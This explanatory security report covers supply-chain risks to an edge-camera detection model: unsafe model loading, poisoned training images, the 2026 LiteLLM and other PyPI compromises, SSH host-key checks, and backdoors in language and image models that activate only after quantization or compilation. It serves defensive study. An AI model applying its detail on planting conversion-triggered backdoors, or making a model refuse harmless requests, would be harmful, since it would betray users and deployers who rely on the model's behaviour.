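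Users get limited help with that decision. Siddiq and colleagues found that only one of the five sites, Hugging Face, had a documented system for scanning uploads automatically, and that none fully isolated custom code while it ran. In online discussions, some developers thought `trust_remote_code` only let the library read a model's description.

An attacker can also alter a model in the cache folder, where libraries keep downloaded copies to avoid fetching them again. Siddiq and colleagues describe an attacker who changes the cached copy, so that the next load runs the attacker's code even though the public repository is clean. On a shared training host, any account that can write to the cache could do this.

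Data-only formats such as Safetensors remove the most direct route, because a Safetensors file holds the weights with their names and shapes, and no instructions to run. The code that defines the network still has to come from outside the file. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2026) points out that sharing only weights shifts trust to the architecture, custom layers, preprocessing and software packages.

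The software that reads a supposedly safe format can also have flaws. In early 2025, researchers disclosed a way to run code through Keras model files even with Keras's safe mode on. Hugging Face added detection rules for it, but weeks later some of the site's other scanners still missed files that used it.

Digregorio and colleagues therefore watch what a model does to the computer. Loading a model normally involves a small, predictable set of actions, so an unexpected network connection or new program is suspicious. They tested their tool on 77,974 models from Hugging Face, 31 demonstration attacks and 334 models from earlier research, and found no missed attacks or false alarms. The tool looks only for attempts to take over the host, so it would not flag a model whose only fault is a backdoor in its weights, whatever the file format.

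### Images returning from the field

The camera boards send pictures back for retraining, so a compromised board can influence the next model for the whole fleet by altering its pictures or leaving some out. A board that never returned pictures of cyclists at night would make the next training set weaker in those conditions, even though every picture it did send would be genuine.

The effect of altered pictures depends heavily on who labels them. If team members label every picture, an attacker controls what is in the image but not what the model learns to call it. If the team saves time by using the board's own detections as labels, the attacker controls both. A board running a tampered model would then also pass its errors on to the next model, even if no attacker tampered with the training data directly.

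One board's contribution may be too small to detect. If all 50 boards send equal numbers of pictures, and returned pictures make up a quarter of the next training set, one board supplies 2% of the returned pictures and 0.5% of the whole set. In tests by Rahaman and colleagues, two data scanners found none of the altered images at that share. Those tests used small pictures of single objects, so they don't show whether 0.5% would be enough to plant a backdoor in the team's detector.

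Checking the files' format won't catch poisoned data. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) describes a training platform that validates the structure and content of datasets, and acknowledges that a valid but poisoned dataset would pass. The team can reduce the risk by recording which board sent each picture, limiting any one board's share, and having people label at least a sample without seeing the board's answer. Boards should upload to a holding area and have no write access to the training set. If a board later turns out to have been compromised, the team can remove its pictures and retrain.

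### Separate accounts, write-once storage and isolated jobs

The easiest control is to give each person and each automated job a separate account with access only to what it needs. The training job needs only read access to the images. A notebook for drawing graphs needs to read the results but not write to the checkpoint folder. Hawkins also recommends running notebooks without administrator rights, keeping passwords out of them, restricting access to the storage behind the registry, and deleting unused computers. Separate accounts don't stop someone who gains root access, or an insider who misuses the access their work requires.

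Write-once storage lets a job add a checkpoint but prevents anyone from replacing or deleting it for a set period. It would stop an attacker who gains access on Tuesday from changing Monday's weights. It doesn't help if Monday's run was already compromised, and it is much weaker if an administrator account on the training host can switch it off, so the team should control the setting from an account that the host can't use.

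AIBoMGen isolates its training jobs in containers, which are restricted environments with their own files and limited access to the rest of the machine. The containers run without root access and with read-only system files. Only the platform can write to its storage, and users read their own files through links that expire. Vandendriessche and colleagues note that an attacker who escapes from the container could still compromise the process, and they suggest adding stronger isolation layers.

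### Training records and promotion gates

A team also needs to know which inputs and steps produced a given model. AIBoMGen records these automatically for each job. It collects the dataset, starting model, settings and software environment, runs the training, hashes the inputs and outputs, and signs the result. Someone who later receives the model can compare its hash with the recorded one.

Creating the record took 0.35 to 0.39 seconds per job in tests on a computer with a consumer GPU. The time hardly changed with the length of training, so it added about 3% to a 13-second job and less than 0.2% to one that lasted nearly four minutes. These models were small, and larger files take longer to hash. *Sentry* reports that hashing GPT2-XL, a language model with about 1.6 billion weights, took up to 26 seconds, and that doing the work on a GPU made model checks up to 269 times faster. The camera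 team doesn't need GPU hashing, because ordinary hashing at the same speed would process a 7.4 MB file in about 0.03 seconds, assuming GPT2-XL's weights take up 6.4 GB.

The larger drawback is lost flexibility. AIBoMGen's users can upload inputs and choose parameters, but they can't run their own scripts. The prototype supports only certain classification and regression tasks in TensorFlow, so the camera team would have to extend it before using it to train a YOLO detector in PyTorch. Vandendriessche and colleagues don't intend the current version for production use.

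A record protects a model only if someone checks it. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, propose checking records at a promotion gate, which a file must pass before it enters a trusted environment. The gate checks signed claims about how a model was trained and what it needs to run, scans the files, and then allows, quarantines or blocks the model. It records each decision for later review.

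In their example, a team downloads a model with no identified signer, in a format that can run code when loaded. The gate quarantines it and lists what is missing. The team can then convert the model to a safer format, obtain evidence of its origin, or load it in an isolated environment and watch what it does. If the model tries to start unexpected programs or connect to the internet, the gate blocks it.

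The camera team could put one gate before pretrained weights reach the training host and another before the laptop accepts the trained model. Tan and colleagues have not yet measured how long their checks take, how many harmless models the checks quarantine, or how much staff time the reviews require. They also acknowledge that static checks can't fully detect a subtle backdoor. For a team that imports one set of pretrained weights a year, a written checklist and a second person's approval may provide much of the benefit.

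### When a compromised host writes its own record

A training record is only as reliable as the system that creates it. Vandendriessche and colleagues state that an attacker who could run code on an AIBoMGen worker could falsify the record or tamper with the files. For example, the attacker might train the model on altered images but record the hash of the clean ones. The signature would still be valid, and every hash in the record would match a real file.

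One recommended defense is to keep the signing key in a hardware security module, a device that signs without revealing the key. This prevents theft of the key, but a compromised platform could still use the module to sign a false record, so something outside the attacker's control has to confirm what happened.

On a rented server, the hardware could help protect the training record from forgery. Vandendriessche and colleagues review two systems that use hardware this way. Atlas records training steps using a protected area of Intel processors. AICert uses a security chip's measurements of the software at startup to tie the settings, dataset hashes and final weights together. These systems make it harder for an intruder with an ordinary administrator account to forge a record, but they require particular hardware, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract information from protected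 processor areas. AICert also gives only a coarse view of what happens after startup.

As a simpler check, the camera team can hash its images and training code on the laptop before uploading them, then compare the hashes with the host's record. A mismatch would reveal a changed input, but a match wouldn't prove that the host used those files. The team could also repeat the training on another provider's server. The two sets of weights would differ, so the team would have to compare the models' outputs on test images, which could still miss a rare trigger.

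## What can alter a model on the developer workstation?

The developer workstation holds logins to the training host and to every board. It also runs a lot of code that other people wrote, and it rewrites the model file during conversion. An attacker who gets onto the workstation can edit the model package there, tamper with the converter, or use the developer's logins to change a model on another machine. Even without access to the workstation, someone who controlled the weights earlier can prepare them so that an untampered converter brings out a hidden behaviour.

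### Why logins are easy to steal

On most laptops, an SSH user key is an ordinary file in the developer's home folder, and any program the developer runs can read it. A passphrase encrypts the file, but many developers use a helper program that keeps the unlocked key in memory so that they don't have to retype the passphrase. Malicious code needs to run only once to copy a key, and the attacker still has the copy after the code is deleted.

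Python packages give attackers a convenient way to run code on developers' machines. Most come from the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public site, and installing one package usually installs others it depends on. In 2026, attackers twice published malicious versions of LiteLLM, an open-source package that lets a program call many AI providers through one interface. The camera team doesn't need LiteLLM to convert a detector, but could unknowingly install it along with one of the AI agent frameworks that depend on it.

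### LiteLLM in March 2026

The March attack started with Trivy, a security scanner from Aqua Security that LiteLLM ran automatically on its build system. Aqua was replacing its credentials after an earlier breach, but it didn't revoke all the old ones at the same time. In a statement quoted in Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks*, Aqua said the attacker could have used a still-valid login to steal the new credentials.

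On 19 March, the attackers published a malicious version of Trivy that searched build systems for credentials. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces the campaign through several other projects and attributes it to TeamPCP, the group that also attacked exposed Ray dashboards. On 24 March, the attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI. LiteLLM's public source code was unchanged, so reviewing it would not have revealed the attack.

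In version 1.82.7, the malicious code ran when a program used LiteLLM's proxy server. Version 1.82.8 added a startup file that Python reads every time it starts, so the code also ran with unrelated programs. If the camera team had installed 1.82.8 alongside its converter, starting a conversion would have run the malicious code.

The malware collected SSH keys, cloud credentials, database passwords, command history, and build-system secrets. It encrypted them, sent them to the attackers' server, and installed a background service that fetched and ran more code.

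A bug in the malware quickly exposed the theft. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* explains that the malware started a new Python process, which read the startup file and started another, until the machine ran out of memory. Callum McMahon, a research scientist at FutureSearch, investigated the crash and found the malicious file.

Accounts differ on how long the packages were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes, starting at 10:39 UTC. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, with more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI carried out the quarantine, so its figure is probably more reliable. LiteLLM advises anyone who installed or upgraded the package between 10:39 and 16:00 that day to check for the malicious versions.

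### LiteLLM in October 2026

After the March attack, LiteLLM rebuilt its release pipeline and adopted PyPI's Trusted Publishers, which replaces long-lived upload tokens with short-lived ones. This made it harder to upload with a stolen token, as the March attacker had done, but in October an attacker took control of the pipeline.

The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) reports LiteLLM's findings that on 27 May the company accidentally published a file containing the master key to its Agent Platform, a tool for running AI agents. Staff noticed quickly, removed the file and noted that the key needed revoking, but nobody revoked it.

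| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 October | The attacker enters the Agent Platform with the old key and copies a token for GitHub, where LiteLLM keeps its code |
| 10 October, 22:11 | The attacker uses that token to run jobs that steal two engineers' tokens |
| 21 October, 10:08 to 11:08 | The attacker overrides code protections and points the release pipeline at a lookalike repository |
| 21 October, 11:39 | The pipeline publishes malicious version 1.107.0 to PyPI |
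| 21 October, 11:46 | The pipeline publishes Docker images, which are ready-to-run copies of the software |
| 21 October, 12:06 | A researcher at the security company Upwind reports the attack |
| 21 October, 13:23 | PyPI quarantines the package |
| 21 October, 14:20 | The affected Docker Hub labels no longer lead to malicious images |

The package was therefore available on PyPI for about 1 hour 44 minutes, and the Docker images for about two and a half hours.

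LiteLLM normally required a special account locked to a physical device in its office to approve each release. That week it had relaxed the rule to publish fixes faster, letting any two engineers release a version. The attacker used one stolen token to start the release and another to approve it. LiteLLM (2026) acknowledges in its incident reports that its own pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious version.

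According to The Hacker News' *LiteLLM Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Delivering Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (2026), the malware collected cloud tokens, private keys, browser data and login files for AI development tools. The article doesn't mention SSH keys specifically, but they are private keys, so a developer should assume the malware took them. Like the worse of the two March versions, it ran whenever Python started. It also checked every hour for new code from the attacker.

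### Two related incidents

On 17 November 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of Microsoft's Agent Framework, a package for building AI agents, 33 minutes apart. The Hacker News' *Attackers Compromise Microsoft's Agent Framework PyPI Package to Steal Cloud Credentials* (2026) reports that these versions, too, ran every time Python started. They collected cloud, Git and Hugging Face credentials, but the published list of targeted credentials doesn't mention SSH keys. A stolen Hugging Face token with write access would let an attacker replace a model the team stores there.

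The malware also requested new access tokens from Microsoft's cloud, so a team that changed only its stored passwords would still have been partly exposed. PyPI had quarantined both versions by the next day. It is unclear how the attackers gained the right to publish.

An earlier attack, in December 2022, involved PyTorch, which is software for training models. Someone uploaded a malicious package named `torchtriton` to PyPI, the same name as a component of PyTorch's nightly test builds. Pip gave priority to the PyPI copy over the real one on PyTorch's own server. Linux users who installed a nightly build with pip between 25 and 30 December could receive the malicious package, which collected files from their home folders, including SSH keys. The stable releases were unaffected.

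The attackers in these four incidents collected credentials, but the published accounts don't report that anyone used them to change weights or a model package. This is weak evidence that no model was altered, because few victims would have had a trusted copy to compare with. The LiteLLM malware could also run any code the attackers sent, which would be enough to edit a package on the laptop.

### Coding agents that use a developer's logins

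The October attack also shows the risk of giving coding agents a person's credentials. LiteLLM's Agent Platform held a GitHub token so that its agents could propose code changes. The token belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation, and LiteLLM had not restricted the token's permissions. By copying it, the attacker gained owner-level access to every repository without having to trick an agent into doing anything.

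An agent on the camera team's laptop would create a similar risk if it ran under the developer's account. It could read the SSH keys, log in to the boards and overwrite the finished package. The team can instead give the agent a separate account on the laptop and a token that only lets it propose changes to one repository. A person should review those changes before they reach the conversion script, because the agent could otherwise alter the model through it.

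### Why conversion changes the hash

Conversion usually has three steps. Export writes the trained model into a format that other tools can read, such as ONNX. Quantization stores the model's numbers with fewer bits. Compilation translates the model's operations into a form that suits a particular chip. Tools may combine these steps, but each one changes the file's bytes, so the package's hash can't match the hash of the trained weights.

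Quantization also discards information. Suppose a converter divides each weight by 0.01 and rounds the result to the nearest whole number. Every weight between 0.115 and 0.125 becomes 12, which the device treats as 0.12. Many different full-precision models therefore become the same 8-bit model, even though they don't all behave alike before conversion.

### Weights that change behaviour after quantization

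*Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) describes how an attacker can use this freedom to make a model that behaves normally at full precision and maliciously after quantization. The attacker first makes a malicious model and works out how far each weight can move without changing its rounded value. Further training within those limits makes the full-precision model behave normally, but quantization still produces the original malicious model. In one example, a translation model renders "friendly forces" as "hostile forces" only after quantization.

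*ReQOR* (2026) considers language models that, once quantized, insert the attacker's content, refuse harmless requests or comply with harmful ones. These models may need no trigger in the prompt, because quantization itself turns the behaviour on. Testing only the full-precision model would miss the problem, but ordinary tests of the quantized model might find it.

In image models, the attacker can still add a trigger, which makes the backdoor harder to find even after conversion. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) repeats an earlier attack of this kind on Tiny-ImageNet, a dataset of small images. At full precision, the prepared model was about 83% accurate on ordinary images, as was a comparison model with a conventional backdoor. After conversion to 8 bits, the precision the camera team uses, the trigger worked more than 90% of the time.

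Such an attacker needs control of the weights before they reach the laptop. Someone who publishes pretrained weights could attempt it, but the camera team trains those weights further on its own pictures, which would probably move many of them outside the attacker's limits. An attacker who can edit the finished weights on the training host avoids this problem.

Attackers can also tamper with the converter instead of the trained weights. *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack called QURA that adds a backdoor by choosing whether to round particular weights up or down. It succeeded nearly 100% of the time in most tests, with negligible loss of accuracy. Some legitimate converters also choose the rounding direction weight by weight to preserve accuracy, so unusual rounding isn't evidence of an attack.

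*Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026) describes another variation of the attack, for language models. It needs only a malicious adapter, a small set of extra weights that developers add to a model to specialise it. The attacker changes neither the main model nor the quantization method, so a hash check on the main model alone would pass.

### Backdoors that appear after compilation

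Even a compiler that nobody has tampered with can activate a backdoor in a model. Computers round the results of decimal arithmetic, so (a + b) + c can differ very slightly from a + (b + c). Compilers introduce these differences when they reorder calculations to make a model faster.

In *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025) prepared models that amplify those differences. They adjusted a threshold inside each model so that an input would normally cross it only if the input contained the trigger and the model had been compiled. Crossing the threshold made the model give the attacker's answer.

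The tests covered six models, three official compilers and two kinds of hardware. Before compilation the trigger had no effect, and four backdoor detectors, including Neural Cleanse and STRIP, found nothing. After compilation the trigger worked every time. On ordinary images, the original and compiled models always gave the same answer, so comparing their answers on such images would not have revealed the attack.

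Chen, Peng and colleagues also looked for accidental triggers in 100 of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face and found them in 31. They searched for inputs on which a model's two highest scores were almost equal, so a tiny numerical change could reverse their order. This shows that compilation can change answers in popular models, but an attacker has much less control over these near-ties than over a deliberate backdoor. The study did not test Rockchip's converter, so it isn't known whether the attack would work on the camera team's boards.

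### Ordinary conversion errors

Conversion tools also alter models by mistake. In *OODTE*, Louloudakis and Rajan (2025) tested the ONNX Optimizer, which simplifies a model's graph without reducing numerical precision, by running 130 well-known models before and after optimisation. With default settings, the tool crashed or produced an invalid model for 12 of the models (9.2%).

Of the 93 classification models, 28 (30.1%) gave different outputs afterwards. Their top answers stayed the same, and only the lower-ranked ones differed. In the worst case, an image classifier called ResNet50-caffe2, the ten highest-ranked labels differed for 13% of images. The study covered 130 models, although Schulz and colleagues describe the result as a change in accuracy across more than 500.

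The results for object detectors matter more to the camera team. Two versions of YOLOv3, an older relative of the team's model, kept the same top labels but drew some boxes in different places. The average overlap between the old and new boxes was 84.81%, where 100% is an exact match. If the team counts a vehicle when its box crosses a line in the picture, a shifted box could change the count even when the label is correct.

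An error can also make a calculation wrong without making the file invalid. *Tensor-Algebraic Property Skeletons* (2026) describes a fault in how ONNX-MLIR, a compiler for ONNX models, handled an operation that rearranges image data. For two groups of values, *a b c d* and *e f g h*, the correct result is *a e b f c g d h*, but the compiler returned *a b c d e f g h*. Because the values were in the wrong order, the next layer would have applied its weights to the wrong ones.

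Such errors can hide tampering. The camera team already expects 8-bit conversion to lower the model's accuracy score to about 0.463. If tampering lowered it to 0.460, the team would probably blame the calibration images or a converter update, and would usually be right to do so.

### Comparing the model before and after conversion

The team can make tampering harder to hide by comparing the model's outputs after each conversion step. A single accuracy test at the end combines the large changes that quantization normally causes with the much smaller ones that other steps should cause.

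The trained model and its full-precision export should agree very closely. When Chen, Peng and colleagues compared ordinary models with their compiled versions on 100 random images, the outputs differed by about one part in a million or less, and every label matched. Those models were classifiers, so the team should set its own limit for a detector, but it should investigate even one changed label at this step.

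Quantization needs a looser limit on changed answers, and which answers change matters as much as how many. Rounding tends to change answers that were already uncertain, so if 70 of 5,000 answers change, the team should be more concerned if all 70 were confident detections of cyclists than if they were borderline cases spread across every class. Results from earlier conversions would help the team judge what is normal. For a detector, the team should compare the boxes and confidence scores as well as the labels.

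When a difference looks wrong, Louloudakis and Rajan's software can help find the cause by repeating the optimisation with one type of change at a time. They traced most classification differences to the optimisation tool silently updating old files to a newer format, and others to a faulty merge of two operations. A difference that the team can't reproduce with a fresh copy of the converter is reason to suspect the laptop.

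The team can also convert the same weights on a second, clean machine. This catches different attacks from a comparison of outputs.

| What the attacker changed | Comparison on ordinary images | Second conversion on a clean machine |
|---|---|---|
| The finished package on the laptop | Finds it if ordinary answers change | Finds it |
| The converter on the laptop | Finds it if ordinary answers change | Finds it if the second converter is clean |
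| The weights, so that conversion activates a backdoor | Finds it if ordinary answers change | Misses it, because both machines produce the backdoor |

If the converter writes a timestamp into each file, the team has to compare the contents instead of the hashes. Both machines also need the same calibration images, so the team should record a hash of each image.

Prepared weights are the hardest case. Scanning the trained model isn't enough because the backdoor is inactive until conversion. Scanning the converted model is also difficult, because compiled models often lack the functions that scanners such as Neural Cleanse need to search for a trigger. *Quantization Blindspots* (2025) notes that researchers have tested most backdoor defences only on full-precision models. *ReQOR* repairs a quantized language model using the full-precision version as a reference, on the assumption that only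 quantization activates the malicious behaviour. That wouldn't help with a backdoor that is also active at full precision.

### A separate machine for conversion

The camera team's most useful change would be to convert models on a dedicated machine. An inexpensive x86-64 Linux PC is enough for Rockchip's tools. It should have no email, web browsing, coding agents or unrelated Python projects, and no logins to the boards. The team can install the tools, disconnect the machine from the internet, and then bring in the weights and calibration images. Disconnecting it also stops the Ultralytics exporter from downloading missing packages during a conversion.

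A virtual machine on the everyday laptop is cheaper and would keep a malicious package in another project away from the converter. But it gives little protection once an attacker controls the laptop, because they can usually reach the virtual machine's files from outside.

The team should also fix the exact version of every tool in a lock file that includes package hashes. PyPI warns that the command `pip freeze` records only names and versions, so its output isn't a secure lock file. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations in March took whatever version was newest. Users of LiteLLM's official Docker image escaped that attack because its package versions were fixed. In October the attacker also published malicious Docker images, some under general tags such as "latest", so a team that uses Docker should specify an image by its hash instead of its tag.

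PyPI also recommends waiting before installing new releases, and gives three days as an example. A three-day wait would have kept out both LiteLLM attacks and the malicious Microsoft packages, all of which PyPI quarantined within about a day. It would have been too short for the PyTorch attack, which lasted about five days. Waiting also delays security fixes, so someone has to watch for urgent ones. A lock file doesn't help if the version it pins is already malicious.

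### Keys that malware can't copy

A hardware security key, often a small USB device, can hold a developer's private SSH key and use it without revealing it. Malware that copies the developer's files then can't use them to log in from another computer. Many of these devices can also require a touch for each login.

LiteLLM's experience suggests that a physical approval step is worth keeping even when inconvenient. The attacker had owner-level access from 10 October but didn't publish the malicious version until 21 October, in the week LiteLLM stopped requiring the device in its office. LiteLLM hasn't said that the attacker was waiting for this, and someone with that much access might have found another way. A hardware key also can't stop malware on the laptop from using a connection that is already open while the developer is logged in to a board.

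The everyday laptop shouldn't have permanent access to the boards. The team could install models from a separate machine, or issue a tightly restricted key for each release and have it expire after a few hours. Malware running on the laptop between releases would then find no working login to the boards. A developer who needs to read a board's logs can use an account that can't write to the model directory.

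If malware runs on the laptop, removing the package isn't enough. Datadog Security Labs advise replacing every credential the malware could have reached, rebuilding important systems from clean copies, and reviewing anything published from the exposed machines. The camera team should therefore use a clean machine to remove the old key from the training host and all 50 boards. It should revoke the old credentials all at once, because Aqua replaced its credentials gradually, which may have let the attacker steal the new ones. The team should then convert the model again from a trusted copy of the weights and compare the result with the packages on the boards.

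## How does host key validation protect a model in transit?

The camera team's model travels over SSH twice, once to the laptop and once to the boards. SSH encrypts both transfers, but encryption only helps if the laptop is connected to the right machine, which it checks by validating that machine's host key. Without that check, an attacker's machine can answer in place of the real one and collect a package meant for a board or send altered weights to the laptop.

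### How an SSH connection starts

Ylonen and Lonvick (2006), in *SSH Transport Layer Protocol*, set out the exchange that opens a connection. When the laptop connects to a board, it goes like this:

1. The two machines exchange version strings, some random bytes and lists of the encryption methods they support.
2. The laptop picks a secret random number *x* and sends *e* = *g*ˣ mod *p*. Here *p* is a large prime number, *g* is a fixed number, both are public, and "mod *p*" means the remainder after division by *p*.
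3. The board picks its own secret number *y* and computes *f* = *g*ʸ mod *p*. It also computes *K* = *e*ʸ mod *p*, which will be the shared secret.
4. The board hashes the opening messages, its public host key, *e*, *f* and *K* together. It signs the result, the exchange hash *H*, with its private host key, then sends the laptop its public host key, *f* and the signature.
5. The laptop checks that this public host key really belongs to the board.
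6. The laptop computes *K* = *f*ˣ mod *p*, which gives the same secret, then works out *H* for itself and checks the signature.

Both machines then derive their encryption keys from *K* and *H*, and the developer's login begins.

With toy numbers, let *p* = 23, *g* = 2, *x* = 4 and *y* = 7. The laptop sends 16, the board sends 13, and both compute *K* = 18. An eavesdropper sees 16 and 13 but needs *x* or *y* to compute 18. Finding either is easy when the prime is 23 but infeasible when it is 2,048 bits long. Newer versions of OpenSSH, the most common SSH software, default to methods that should also resist quantum computers, and release 10.1 added a warning for connections that use an older method. With either kind of method, the server still proves its identity with a signature.

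An impostor between the laptop and the board can go through all these steps too. It agrees on one secret with the laptop and a different one with the board, then decrypts what arrives from one and re-encrypts it for the other. Both connections are properly encrypted, and the signature check in step 6 passes because the impostor signs with the private half of its own host key, so only step 5 can expose it.

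The board's public host key isn't secret, so the impostor could send that key instead of its own, but it couldn't produce a matching signature. Passing on a signature from the real board doesn't work either, because that signature covers a different *K*. Ylonen and Lonvick allow a client to skip step 5, but warn that this leaves the connection "insecure against active attacks".

### The known_hosts file and trust on first use

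To carry out step 5, the laptop has to know the board's key in advance. *The Secure Shell (SSH) Protocol Architecture* (Ylonen and Lonvick, 2006) describes two ways to do this. The laptop can keep its own list of machine names and host keys, or it can trust an authority that certifies the keys. Most people use the list, which OpenSSH keeps in the `known_hosts` file.

*Oh SSH-it, what's my fingerprint?* (Neef and Wisiol, 2022) distinguishes three outcomes when the client looks up a key. If the name and key match an entry, the connection goes ahead. If the name has no entry, the client shows the key's fingerprint, a short hash of it, and asks whether to continue. If the name has an entry with a different key, the client shows a large warning that the host's identification has changed.

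When the developer accepts a host key on the first connection, the client saves it and expects the same key from then on. This approach, called trust on first use, protects every later connection if the first one reached the right machine. If an impostor answered the first time, the laptop has saved the impostor's key, and the client will show a warning when the developer later connects to the real board.

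Ylonen and Lonvick knew that accepting unchecked host keys was a weakness, and they recommended that SSH software should not normally do so by default. They kept the option because there was no widely used system for distributing host keys, and because people don't adopt security tools that are hard to use. They expected a transition period, but twenty years later most SSH clients still trust a host's key on first use.

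OpenSSH's `StrictHostKeyChecking` setting controls what happens when a key is new or has changed. OpenBSD's *ssh_config(5)*, the official manual page, gives these values:

| Setting | New host | Changed host key |
|---|---|---|
| `yes` | Refuses until someone adds the key by hand | Refuses |
| `ask` (the default) | Asks the user, then saves the key | Refuses |
| `accept-new` | Saves the key without asking | Refuses |
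| `no` or `off` | Saves the key without asking | Connects, with some restrictions |

A script that updates 50 boards overnight can't answer SSH's host key prompt, so developers often choose one of the last two settings. Boelen's *SSH StrictHostKeyChecking option* suggests `accept-new` for people who connect to many systems. That setting is much safer than `no`, but it accepts an impostor's key on the first connection without showing anyone the fingerprint.

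The restrictions under `StrictHostKeyChecking no` help a little. The warning that Neef and Wisiol reproduce shows that OpenSSH turns off password login when a host key has changed, so an impostor can't collect a password that way. Login with a user key still works, though, so the impostor can still send the developer a file.

### What an impostor can do

To intercept a connection, an attacker must control part of the network path, such as a router at the road junction or the Wi-Fi the developer uses. The consequences depend on the direction of the transfer and how the developer logs in.

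| Transfer | Login | What the impostor gets | What happens to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Download from training host | Password | The password, and with it the real weights | The laptop can receive an altered copy of the real weights |
| Download from training host | User key | No access to the training host | The laptop can receive a substitute prepared in advance |
| Upload to board | Password | The package and the password | The board can receive an altered package |
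| Upload to board | User key | The package | The board keeps its old model |
| Either | User key, with a forwarded agent | The package on an upload, and logins in the developer's name | The same as with a password |

The login method doesn't protect a laptop from downloading a bad file, because an impostor can accept any password or key without checking it and then send any file. A user key does make a convincing substitute harder to produce. An attacker who steals a password can log in to the real training host, fetch that day's weights and change them slightly. Without the password, the attacker has to offer some other model, whose accuracy may not match what the developer saw at the end of training.

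A malicious server may also be able to choose where the file goes. OpenSSH's *release 10.4* (2026) fixes a flaw in the `sftp` program that let a server put a download in an unexpected location on the user's machine.

If an upload uses password authentication, an attacker impersonating the board can alter what reaches it. *The Secure Shell (SSH) Authentication Protocol* (Ylonen and Lonvick, 2006) specifies that the client sends the password inside the encrypted connection, so the machine at the other end can read it. The attacker can then use the password to log in to the real board and install an altered package, while passing the board's replies back to the laptop so that the developer sees a normal session. If all 50 boards have the same password, the attacker can log in to any of them.

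A user key prevents this. To log in, the laptop signs a block of data that starts with the session identifier, which is the exchange hash *H* from the opening exchange. The laptop's session with the impostor has a different *H* from the impostor's session with the board, so the board rejects the laptop's signature if the impostor passes it on. For an ordinary key login, the SSH standard rules out Neef and Wisiol's suggestion that an impostor could use the victim's credentials to get into the real server even when the victim doesn't use a password.

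The attacker still gets a copy of the package and can report that the installation succeeded. The board keeps running its old model while the developer believes it has the new one. Asking the board for its model version over the same connection wouldn't help, since the attacker would answer. The team could catch this if each board included a hash of its current model with the traffic counts it sends by another route.

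An impostor can also get around the user key, because in SSH the server tells the client which login methods it will accept. The impostor can refuse the key and ask for a password, which a developer in a hurry may type. The team should therefore turn off password login in the laptop's SSH settings as well as on the boards.

The exception in the table's last row concerns the agent, a program that keeps a developer's unlocked key in memory. Some developers forward the agent so that they can log in to one machine and then connect from it to another. Forwarding lets the first machine request signatures from the agent on the laptop. If the first machine is an impostor, it can request a signature for its own session with the real board, and the board will accept it.

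OpenSSH's *SSH agent restriction* advises against agent forwarding and recommends `ProxyJump`, which connects to one machine through another without giving the intermediate machine use of the agent. The agent can ask for confirmation before each signature, but few people turn this on, and the pop-up can't show which machine the login is for. Newer versions can limit a key to named destinations, but LWN, a Linux news site, notes that an attacker who hijacks the agent connection can still request logins to those destinations. The camera team would have to include its boards among them, so the attacker could still request logins to the boards.

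A signature on the file itself would reveal a change even if an attacker had hijacked the connection.

### Do people check fingerprints?

The little evidence available suggests that hardly anyone verifies a server's key. Gutmann (2011), in *Do Users Verify SSH Keys?*, planned to test whether people would notice a false fingerprint that resembled the real one. Gutmann first asked IT support staff at two large organisations, with several thousand computer-literate users, how many users had called or emailed to verify a server's key when it changed. The staff couldn't remember or find a record of a single case in several years. Gutmann dropped the experiment because look-alike fingerprints couldn't lower a verification rate that already appeared to be zero.

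This evidence rests on what support staff at two organisations remembered, and some users may have checked in a way that left no trace, such as by asking a colleague. But Kayali, Schmitt and Roesner (2025) reached the same view more recently, writing that even knowledgeable users fail to verify fingerprints and that passwords are still the main way people log in over SSH.

Comparing fingerprints by eye is also unreliable. Gutmann prints a real fingerprint and a false one that both begin with 86:9c:cc and end with d7, and a person who glances only at the two ends would accept either. Current OpenSSH clients let the user paste the expected fingerprint at the prompt, and the client then compares the two. This removes the problem if the user has a trustworthy copy to paste.

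The practical risk is less certain. In *Fix it*, Hennig, Neef and Mayer say that stealing a login this way requires several conditions at once, such as password login, a manual fingerprint check, a first connection and an attacker on the network path, and they think this probably limits the attack outside laboratories. Password login is common, though. They cite a study in which more than 65% of SSH servers reachable from the internet allowed it, and *How to detect SSH key reuse*, by runZero, a company that scans its customers' networks, reports about 92% in its own survey. An attacker who only wants to replace a download doesn't need password login.

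### Devices that share a host key

The check also fails if two machines have the same host key, which has happened on a large scale with embedded devices. In 2015, the security consultancy SEC Consult examined the firmware of more than 4,000 devices from over 70 vendors, including routers and internet-connected cameras. SecurityWeek's *Reuse of Cryptographic Keys Exposes Millions of IoT Devices* reports that SEC Consult found 580 different private keys in the firmware. About 90 were SSH keys in use on 0.9 million internet-connected machines. Some competing vendors' devices had the same keys because the vendors had built their firmware from the same chip maker's development kit.

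Anyone who downloaded the firmware could extract the private key and impersonate every device that used it. CERT/CC's *Embedded devices use non-unique X.509 certificates and SSH host keys* (2015) also lists passive decryption, in which an eavesdropper reads the traffic. SSH connections set up as described above should be vulnerable to impersonation but not to passive decryption, because a host key only signs the exchange and the encryption keys come from *x* and *y*. CERT/CC knew of no practical fix for most of the products and advised owners to replace the keys themselves where they could.

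The problem has continued. In a later audit, runZero found more than 350 host keys shared by unrelated organisations, and thousands more shared keys on the wider internet. runZero counted keys, not devices, so the result doesn't show whether the number of affected devices has risen or fallen since 2015. According to runZero, keys are usually shared because a vendor generates them while building a system image, when each device should generate its own the first time it starts.

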